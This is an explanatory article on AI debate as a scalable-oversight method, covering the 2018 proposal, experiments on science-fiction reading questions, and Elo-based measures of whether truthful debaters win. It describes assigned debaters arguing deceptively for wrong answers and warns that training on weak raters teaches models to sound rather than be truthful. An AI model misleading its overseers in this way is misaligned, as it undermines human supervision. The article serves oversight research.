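# Do truthful positions win more often as language-model debaters grow stronger?

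## How does a debate before a weaker judge work?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two copies of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) argue for different answers to a question over a few rounds, and then a judge, either a person or a less able model, picks an answer. Researchers treat debate as a branch of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI that keep working as the systems grow more capable.

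Debate before a weaker judge is meant to address a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters can't, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

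### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. A developer would train the agents by having a model play this game against itself many times, as programs had already learned to play Go.

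"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of dispute until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge never hears a full list of either place's merits. The complete case for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments and replies, but if both sides always choose their best move, one path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree.

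Irving and colleagues analyzed debate formally by replacing the human judge with a simple algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer a modest class of questions. If one agent may give H a supporting argument x to check, H can also answer questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", a class called NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, H can answer questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", meaning that some argument survives every possible rebuttal. When the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

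Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and the dispute soon shrinks to one number. The judge does some addition and tests that number for primality. Irving and colleagues offered such results only as analogies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras noted in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest debater may also have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

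When judges and agents fall short of perfect play, the proposal depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this assumption holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in a given setting has to be tested by experiment.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one such experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image and named different digits, one of them wrong. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that the agents chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the agents took turns choosing the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. It won 74.4% when the liar could change its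 answer during the game.

Two choices in this small test shaped nearly everything that followed. In the game as proposed, agents pick their own answers, so nobody has to lie. The experimenters instead assigned one agent to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy. They also had no machines that reasoned better than people, so, in their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the agents information the judge lacked.

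### One debate, step by step

The easiest debate format to follow is the one Khan, Hughes and colleagues used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In an invented short story, for example, a salvage captain named Venn flies towards a drifting ship that is broadcasting a distress call, then turns back. The question is why. The experimenters offer a correct answer, that she realises the call is a recording, and an incorrect one, that she lacks the fuel to get home.

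Two copies of the same model are each assigned one answer to defend. The copy with the right answer is the correct side and the other is the incorrect side, regardless of which answer either would have chosen on its own. Both copies receive the whole story and nearly identical instructions to persuade the judge. The judge receives the question and the two answers, but not the story.

In the first round both sides write at the same time, so neither sees the other's argument first. Each has at most 150 words. The correct side quotes a line in which the voice on the call coughs at the same point every ninety seconds. The incorrect side quotes the ship's engineer, who warns early on that the tank is almost empty. Software marks quotations that exactly match the story as genuine, and the experimenters tell the judge to trust only those.

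From the second round on, each side can read and attack the other's earlier arguments. The correct side now quotes a later passage, in which the engineer finds that the fuel gauge has stuck. The incorrect side replies that the engineer never tells the captain. In the third round, the correct side quotes the captain's log, where she gives the recording as her reason, and the incorrect side suggests that she wrote the entry to spare the engineer's feelings. The incorrect side's quotes are all real, but its argument is deceptive because it leaves out evidence and makes up a motive at the end.

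The judge then reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words, and picks an answer. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that let each side criticise its opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. When the judge was a language model, they ran each judgement twice with the order of the debaters swapped, because model judges tend to favour an answer based on its position.

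Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer, and guessing would give 50%. It describes debates between equally strong debaters. To compare debaters of different strength, researchers also run matches between different models and rate them on the Elo scale used in chess. They can then measure how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for the right answer.

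### What a debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy, say 75%, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced the baseline that most later studies use, which they called consultancy. The judge interacts with a single model or person, the consultant, who argues for one assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge knows that it may be wrong. The consultant gets twice as many words per round as a debater, so the judge reads the same amount of text in both conditions.

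Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which one unreliable expert addresses one person who cannot check the facts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. But a chatbot in ordinary use is usually right more than half the time, while a consultant, by design, is not, so outperforming consultancy shows that a protocol is better than an unusually dishonest adviser.

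Two further conditions serve as a floor and a ceiling for the judge's accuracy. In the floor condition, the judge answers the question unaided. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) calls this direct question-answering. In the ceiling condition, the judge sees everything the debaters see.

How easily a debate can improve on an unaided judge's accuracy depends on what makes the judge weaker. In the Venn example, the judge has an information gap because the debaters have read a text that it cannot see. An unaided judge is then close to guessing, so almost any honest help raises accuracy, and consultancy is the more demanding comparison. With an ability gap, everyone sees the same material but the judge reasons less well than the debaters, as when a small model judges two large ones arguing over a mathematics problem. An unaided judge may already do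 well here, and a debate can lower its accuracy.

The ability gap is closer than the information gap to the situation that worried Irving and colleagues, but it is harder to set up cleanly because the experimenter must show that the judge could not have answered alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this by recording each judge's answer before and after the debate. The paper also reports the objection that an information-gap experiment cannot fully test the advantages theory predicts for debate when only the debaters can see the text and they can prove their quotations genuine.

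### The reading task

Most of the early experiments nevertheless used an information gap, and nearly all of those took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writers read each text in full before composing questions with four possible answers. The researchers then gave the questions to one group of readers with no time limit and to another that had 40 seconds with the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. They classed a question as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and about half of the questions were hard by this test. In a later check with new readers and no such time limit, the majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

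The unhurried readers also named the wrong answer that came closest to being right. Debate experiments pit this "best distractor" against the correct answer, so the incorrect side always has a plausible answer to defend.

The dataset suits these experiments for several reasons. Its answers are known, so an experimenter can score the judge. Most of the texts are obscure science-fiction stories, mainly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so a judge can rarely guess what happens in them. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with a confidence between 45% and 55%. The stories are also far too long to quote in full, and in the same experiments the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

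The dataset has weaknesses too. *L-Eval*, a 2023 benchmark for models that read long documents, reused 202 of the questions and corrected or deleted some that had faulty answers. It also found that a reader could answer most of the questions from a few extracted paragraphs. Such questions suit a debate in which each side can quote, but they are less informative about disputes where the evidence is scattered or hard to quote. The stories are also in the public domain, so a model may have seen them in training. Testing a model judge unaided is a check on this, and in the 2024 experiments such judges scored 48%, no better than chance.

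### Experiments before 2024

The first results on these questions were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick supporting snippets from the text. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the full passage. The workers rotated through three conditions: the passage only, the passage with snippets, and the passage with both snippets and arguments. No worker judged the same question in more than one condition. Snippets raised accuracy, and workers did best when they had the snippets without the arguments.

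The earlier arguments may have failed to help because neither writer had answered the other. A follow-up by largely the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot. With a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who saw the passage and snippets chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also read both rounds of argument chose correctly 72.2% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, the arguments had no effect.

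Michael and colleagues suspected that the set-up was at fault, because a judge who can skim the passage has little reason to rely on the debaters, and a debater who knows that the exchange ends after one rebuttal can risk a lie in the final speech. So they hid the passage from the judge, let the judge question the debaters after every round, and let the judge decide when to stop. They scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at the outset would score −1.

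The debaters were people, most of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were shorter. Debate between people was the only condition in which the average judge's score, −0.89, was better than a coin flip's. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct side had overlooked evidence it could have used, a mistake that better debaters might avoid.

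When GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, replaced the human debaters, the benefit of debate over consultancy disappeared. Human judges reached 78% accuracy in its debates and 80% in its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated from earlier quotes, against 3% for human debaters. It was also worse than people at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of cases.

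Michael and colleagues interpreted the two sets of figures as showing that, as debaters improve from GPT-4 to skilled humans, accuracy rises in debate and falls in consultancy. The evidence for this trend was weak. Neither GPT-4 figure differed significantly from the human ones. The team added consultancy and GPT-4 only partway through data collection, with a changing group of participants, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides debating skill. The researchers acknowledged that better prompts might have produced better arguments from the model. They also noted that more skilled debaters would argue better for wrong answers as well as right ones, so it was unclear which side would gain more. Answering that question requires varying the skill of model debaters by degrees and measuring how the verdicts change, as Khan and colleagues did in 2024.

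## How is an advantage for the truthful side measured?

To measure which side gains more from skilful debating, researchers need a scale for debating skill and a way to compare a debater's results when arguing for right answers with its results when arguing for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues adapted the chess rating system to do both. Their measurements are relevant to three claims about debate that are easy to confuse.

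One claim is that the correct side wins more than half the time. When both debaters are copies of the same model, this means that judge accuracy is above 50%. Another is that the correct side's advantage grows as the debaters become more skilful, as the title of Khan and colleagues' paper claims. The third is that the judge is more accurate with a debate than without one.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a judge scores 80% alone and 70% after a debate, the correct side still wins most debates, even though debate made the judge less accurate. If accuracy stays at 70% however good the debaters become, the correct side has an edge that does not grow. If the edge starts out negative, it can grow while the wrong answer still wins more often. Kenton and colleagues found that, on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, every debater did better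 with the right answer, but the size of this edge showed no clear trend with skill.

### From verdicts to ratings

The starting point is the win rate. When debater D1 meets debater D2 before a judge on N questions,

win rate of D1 = (number of questions on which the judge picks D1's answer) / N

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran each match again with the debaters' answers swapped and averaged the two win rates. In an invented example, a debater that wins 70% of the debates the first time and 40% after the swap averages 55%, so it is the more persuasive of the two. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so a developer could use it on questions that have no answer key.

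A win rate also depends on the opponent. To put many debaters on one scale, Khan and colleagues ran cross-play debates, in which different debaters face each other, and gave each debater an Elo rating E. The ratings predict results through the formula

average win rate of D1 against D2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a 400-point lead predicts ten-to-one odds of winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the 400 is a convention from chess. A computer searches for the ratings that minimize the total squared error between predicted and observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, to zero. When they refitted the ratings with a different system, TrueSkill, the ranking of the debaters did not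 change.

The answer key comes in at the next step. The experimenters treat each debater as two players, one that always argues for the right answer and one that always argues for the wrong one, and rate them separately. If C1 is D1's rating on right answers and I2 is D2's rating on wrong answers, then

share of debates D1 wins with the right answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400))

A debater's correct-side advantage is its rating on right answers minus its rating on wrong answers, C − I.

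Kenton and colleagues used the same method, splitting each of five debaters into two players, but the formula in their paper divides by 500 instead of 400. A 200-point lead then predicts a win rate of about 72%, compared with 76% under Khan and colleagues' formula, so point values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### From ratings to accuracy

Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in self-play, meaning debates between copies of one model. Both ratings in the last formula then belong to the same debater. Its general skill cancels out, and only the correct-side advantage, A, affects the prediction:

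judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

An advantage of 100 points implies an accuracy of about 64%, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. These figures are predictions from cross-play results, and accuracy in real self-play debates may differ. Khan and colleagues tested the connection by rating debaters on one set of 291 questions and measuring self-play accuracy on a separate set of 400.

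*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a related measure that also works when there is no opponent. The procedure runs twice, once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, the judge gives a probability to the answer the model is defending. The "agent score difference" is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first run and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the difference is about 0.29, using natural logarithms.

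When identical copies debate and write at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript, so the two probabilities add up to one and the score is the log-odds of the right answer. This is the correct-side advantage in different units (one unit is about 174 Elo points), except that it uses the judge's stated probabilities, while Elo uses verdict counts. In a consultancy, the probabilities need not add up to one, because a judge may believe whatever the consultant argues.

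### When the debaters are unequal

The conversion from advantage to accuracy holds only for equally skilled debaters. Take two debaters with invented ratings. Debater A has a rating of +50 on right answers and −50 on wrong ones. Debater B has +400 on right answers and +200 on wrong ones. B is far more skilful and also has twice the correct-side advantage, 200 points against 100. The formula predicts these results:

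| Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Rating lead of the correct side | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (+50) | A (−50) | +100 | 64% |
| B (+400) | B (+200) | +200 | 76% |
| B (+400) | A (−50) | +450 | 93% |
| A (+50) | B (+200) | −150 | 30% |

When A argues for the truth against B, it loses about seven debates in ten, because B defends a falsehood better than A defends the truth. If A and B take turns arguing for the right answer, the judge is correct in about 61% of their debates, which is less often than when either model debates a copy of itself.

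When the weaker debater has the right answer, it wins more than half of the debates only if the skill gap, measured between the midpoints of the two debaters' ratings, is smaller than the average of their correct-side advantages. Here the gap is 300 points and the average advantage is 150, so the weaker debater loses most debates even when it is right. A growing advantage therefore makes the correct side likely to win no matter who argues it only when the two are about equally skilled. Self-play meets this condition by design, but it may not hold when a weaker model criticises a stronger one's answer, as in some of the later proposer-critic studies.

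Copies of one model can also be unequal if the model argues better for what it already believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gave each model separate ratings for arguing with and against its prior belief. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 had nearly identical ratings when arguing for answers they believed, but Claude was rated well below o3 overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. The gap between the two ratings was small both for o3, the strongest debater in the study, and for the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it did not depend only on persuasive strength. A capable model usually believes the right answer, so this effect may account for part of its advantage when arguing the correct side, and it would favor the wrong side on questions where the model is mistaken.

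### What "stronger" can mean

Researchers make debaters stronger in at least three ways, and a result for one of them may not carry over to the others.

The simplest way to make a debater stronger is to use a more capable model. General ability can be measured outside the debate, and Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a given task to stay flat until a model reaches some minimum ability, then rise, and level off once the model has mastered the task. They also rated judges and debaters against each other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because a more capable model strengthens both sides of the debate, so a more capable debater need not be better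 at defeating the judge.

Best-of-N sampling strengthens a debater without changing the model. The debater writes N versions of its argument, a preference model rates how persuasive each one is, and the debater submits the highest-rated one. In Khan and colleagues' version, the preference model had not read the story, and it rated each argument against the same stock reply from an imaginary opponent. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, ratings rose with N until about 16 samples and then levelled off.

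In most of these experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge, so best-of-N selected the arguments that judge preferred. When Khan and colleagues used a different preference model, GPT-4-Base, the link between debater skill and accuracy weakened. The link did not depend entirely on using the same model in both roles, since accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose the best of its own four arguments, which raised its rating but did not significantly raise accuracy.

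The third way is to train a model on the judge's verdicts, rewarding it when it wins. Irving and colleagues intended debate for this use in 2018. Training can change a model's behavior far more than selecting among its existing outputs can, and it can find tactics that the untrained model would almost never produce. Best-of-N approximates training with less compute, so Kenton and colleagues took the lack of a gain in accuracy as a mildly negative sign for training.

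### What can distort the ratings

These studies measure a debater's skill by the judge's verdicts, whichever method made the debater stronger, so the judge's faults affect the ratings. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words and found that ratings rose with length because GPT-4-Turbo favoured long arguments even when they were worse, which is one reason their debates have a strict word limit. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that judges prefer text from their own family of models.

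People may also rank debaters differently than models do. Model judges rated one version of Claude 2.1 higher than one of GPT-3.5 by 139 points, yet human judges were about equally accurate with both. A debater's rating from one judge is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive it will be to another.

Random verdicts also compress the ratings. Imagine a judge who would pick the right answer 76% of the time but flips a coin in half of the debates. The judge's accuracy falls to 63%, and a 200-point rating advantage shrinks to about 90 points. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that debaters' ratings spanned a narrower range with weaker judges than with stronger ones. A smaller advantage with a weak judge may therefore mean only that the judge was not following the arguments.

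A debater whose arguments are close to incoherent gains little from having the truth on its side, so its correct-side advantage will be near zero. Some of the rise in advantage with skill may therefore come from weak debaters learning to use the evidence at all. For supervising capable systems, it matters more whether the advantage keeps growing among debaters that are already competent. Measuring this takes many debates because the differences there are small. With 291 independent questions, an observed win rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, or about 40 Elo points, in each direction.

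Debaters who give up can make a protocol look better than it is. The models in these experiments had training that encourages honesty, and they sometimes conceded when defending a wrong answer. If a model conceded every time, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the debate would be useless on questions where neither the developer nor the model knows the answer. When Khan and colleagues gave the incorrect side advice on how to deceive, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They therefore recommend improving debaters by their overall Elo rating, because conceding lowers that rating even though it widens the correct side's advantage.

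Near its ceiling, accuracy is a poor measure of the truthful side's advantage. An advantage that grows from 0 to 400 Elo points raises accuracy from 50% to 91%, but another 400 points adds only eight percentage points. A flat accuracy curve at the top can therefore mean that the advantage is still growing, or that the debaters cannot help with the remaining questions.

All these measures count verdicts, so they don't measure which true claims debaters choose to present, how they frame them or in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who lead a judge to the correct verdict can still make these choices. In a test of debate with cross-examination, they measured a trade-off between success at the task and how much the debaters disclosed about a hidden variable.

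### Comparing a debate with no debate

A judge who already knows the answer can ignore the transcript and choose the correct side, even against a good argument for the wrong answer. This gives the correct side an advantage that doesn't come from the debate. Khan and colleagues preferred texts hidden from the judge partly for this reason.

Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They reported results using a version of their score that replaces the logarithms and equals twice the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two answers, so the maximum is 2. An unaided judge, which favours whichever answer it already finds more likely, scored 1.24. The debates scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancies between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate did best, but most of its advantage for the truth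 was already present in the unaided judge's score.

In the same experiment, the advantage grew with debater skill both in debates and when the judge read a single argument with no opponent, so the trend does not show that having an opponent caused the growth. The trend is also tentative because the experiment included only five debater set-ups.

Sudhir and colleagues also object to using judge accuracy as the main test of supervision. On a sample of these mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed whatever the model chose to say would be very accurate. But that judge would reward a lie as much as the truth, so training a model on its verdicts would give the model no reason to stay honest. High judge accuracy is therefore evidence of good supervision only if the model sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer.

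For measuring how much a debate helps, Khan and colleagues report the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − unaided accuracy)

A value of 0 means the debate did not help, 1 means it helped as much as letting the judge read the whole text, and a negative value means it did harm. Khan and colleagues reported a value of about 0.6 for debate.

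The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which concerned training and involved no debates. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the setup, a small model learns from correct labels and then labels data to train a larger one. A large model trained on correct labels outperforms the small model, and the measure is the share of that gap closed by training on the small model's labels instead.

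The measure is useful for comparing judges who start from different levels, but it becomes unstable when the gap is small. If a judge scores 80% alone, 83% with a debate and 84% at the ceiling, the debate has recovered 75% of the gap by adding three percentage points. If the unaided judge beats the ceiling, the measure is invalid, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes for the original version. When the debaters are more able than the judge but have no hidden text that could be shown to the judge, the experimenter has to choose another ceiling, such as the debaters' own accuracy on the questions, and the result depends on that choice.

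## What did the first large tournament of debaters find?

In December 2023, Khan and colleagues held a tournament to test whether skilful debating helps the correct side more than the incorrect side. They built 20 debaters of widely varying skill, had them debate each other about science-fiction stories, and rated how well each one argued for right answers and, separately, for wrong ones. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself and counted how often the judge reached the right answer.

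Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilful debaters. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilful. How widely these findings apply depends on why the debaters differed in skill and what they debated.

### Twenty debaters from four models

The 20 debaters were variants of only four language models. Seven used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, five used its GPT-3.5-Turbo, seven used Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and one used Claude 1.3. Newer models have long since replaced all four. Debaters built on the same model differed only in how many drafts or critiques went into each argument.

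Most variants used best-of-N sampling, in which a debater writes N drafts and a preference model is used to pick the best one, with N ranging from 1 to 32. One of the paper's examples uses a story narrated by Corrigan, who meets Gorb, a man claiming to come from another planet. The debater has to argue that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero. One draft quotes Corrigan saying that he draws the line at being cheated himself, and another quotes him admitting that he can appreciate Gorb's cleverness. The preference model gave the debater a more than 99.9% chance of being right with the first draft and about 95% with the second, so the first was the better choice.

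Some variants used critique-and-refinement, either alone or with best-of-N. A critic model that has read the story writes several short critiques of a draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument to address it. Khan and colleagues also tried training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by people who had won debates in Michael and colleagues' study. The trained model was better than the original but weaker than Claude 2.0, and they left it out of the tournament.

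The researchers used a Swiss-style tournament, a format common in chess that pairs players of similar standing, because playing every debater against every other would have taken 190 matches. They first ranked the debaters by results from smaller trials. In each round, every debater met the nearest one in the ranking that it had not yet played, and the researchers then re-sorted the ranking by matches won. They stopped after four rounds, or 40 matches, to save money.

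Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time. GPT-4-Turbo judged all of the debates, about 23,000 in total. Each debater's correct-side advantage is based on eight win rates, four for arguing the right answers and four for arguing the wrong ones.

Khan and colleagues also filtered the questions more strictly than QuALITY's creators had. They kept a question only if every reader without a time limit had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, while most readers with a time limit had got it wrong. The filter makes the answer key reliable, but it also selects questions that the story clearly settles. This helps the correct side, whose advantage could be smaller on questions where the evidence is thin or mixed.

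### How the advantage grew with skill

In the tournament ratings, debaters were more persuasive with right answers than with wrong ones, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. To test whether stronger debaters also led to more accurate judging, Khan and colleagues ran each debater against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge correlated strongly with the debater's rating. They called this weak evidence that debate between perfect players would produce the truth, since their debaters were far from perfect.

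Only the paper's charts show how the advantage grows, because its tables average each debater's wins across right and wrong answers. But the top of the range can be calculated from the reported accuracy. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 debated, the judge was right 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 195 Elo points.

The choice of model affected skill more than best-of-N or critiques did. All three model judges ranked GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 in the top three, and four of the five GPT-3.5-Turbo variants in the bottom four. The middle of the ranking was more mixed. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4.

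Much of the trend therefore comes from comparing a few model families that differ in many ways, including how well they read a long story and how accurately they quote it. Comparisons within one family are cleaner because only the sampling changes, and they also support the trend. Accuracy rose with N for both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

Best-of-N helped weak debaters most. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat single-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo in 77% of debates, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 beat its single-draft version in 60%. The gains disappeared among the strongest debaters. When GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 debated one another, no side won more than 51% of the debates in any match.

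Critiques were less useful than extra drafts. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques won 50.4% of its debates against the plain version, which is no real improvement. It also lost to GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4. Khan and colleagues inferred that models find it harder to write useful critiques than to recognise good arguments.

So the tournament provides plenty of evidence about what happens when poor debaters become good, but little about what happens when good debaters improve further. Evidence about further improvement matters more for supervising systems that are already highly capable.

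### When the stronger debater was wrong

A skilful debater with the wrong answer can beat a weak one with the right answer, as in the previous section's example with invented ratings. This also happened in the tournament, and although the match tables give only averages, they are enough to put a lower limit on how often.

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 won 81.9% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. Half of those debates gave GPT-4-Turbo the right answer and half gave it the wrong one. Even if it had won every debate in which it had the right answer, it must have won at least 63.8% of the others to average 81.9%. The same calculation for the four most lopsided matches gives these results:

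| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's overall win rate | Lowest possible win rate when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single draft | 86.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-2 | 82.9% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single draft | 77.4% | 55% |

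In all four matches, the judge usually picked the wrong answer when the stronger debater was defending it. In the last match, the two debaters were the same model, and the stronger one's only advantage was having 16 drafts to choose from. The paper's title therefore describes debates in which both sides improve together.

### Why consultancy went the other way

With GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 as the debater or consultant, Khan and colleagues reported these accuracy figures:

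| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, well above its accuracy after a debate. The judge was still much more accurate after a debate than with a consultant, when it scored 54%. That score means it believed a consultant arguing for the right answer only eight percentage points more often than one arguing for the wrong answer.

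The researchers also varied the consultants' skill, and judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Best-of-N sampling helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right answers. Khan and colleagues suspected that honesty training had left the models with more room to improve at defending wrong answers.

Part of the fall follows from arithmetic. A consultant has no opponent, so it can win every time, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, and the consultant is wrong half the time. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is at most 60%. In this setup, once a consultant wins more than half the time, judge accuracy cannot exceed 150% minus the consultant's win rate. A consultant that wins every time leaves the judge with 50% accuracy, a point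 Khan and colleagues added to their data when they fitted a line to the trend.

Debate has no such ceiling. When two copies of a model argue, one of them has to lose, and their general skill cancels out, as in the self-play formula. This is the strongest reason to expect debate to hold up better than consultancy as models become more persuasive, but it shows only that accuracy can rise, which happens if the correct side gains more than the incorrect side.

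The decline in consultancy may also depend on the task, since Sudhir and colleagues found the opposite trend on school mathematics problems.

### The human judges

To get the figures for human judges, Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, an annotation company, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges trained on easier questions and learned the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged hard questions without feedback. The researchers then kept the 21 people who agreed most with the others and wrote adequate explanations. They chose not to select people by accuracy, because they wanted a method that would still work on hard questions without an answer key.

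The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. Each judge saw a given question only once, in either a debate or a consultancy, with or without the chance to ask questions between rounds. In consultancies where the judge could not ask questions, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant in advance. Judges gave their confidence in each answer in steps of five percentage points and could not choose 50%, so they always had to pick a side.

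Judges were more accurate with debates than with consultancies, both when they could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they could not (p = 0.001). Being able to ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates. Their more confident verdicts were more often correct. In debates without questions, judges gave about 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

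Two details make the comparison with unaided judges less exact. The 60% baseline came from a separate set of 24 questions, because a person's first judgement of a question would influence any second one. The 953 judgements also covered only 47 stories, so a few unusual stories could shift the averages.

The evidence that accuracy grows with debater skill is much weaker for human judges than for model judges. Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with versions of GPT-4, starting with one that used neither best-of-N nor critiques. Across these and the main test, human judges' accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% in debates where they could not ask questions. It did not clearly rise as debaters improved, and the most heavily optimised debaters were in the middle of the range, at 88%. However, the experiments used different sets of debate questions, so a small gain could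 have gone unnoticed.

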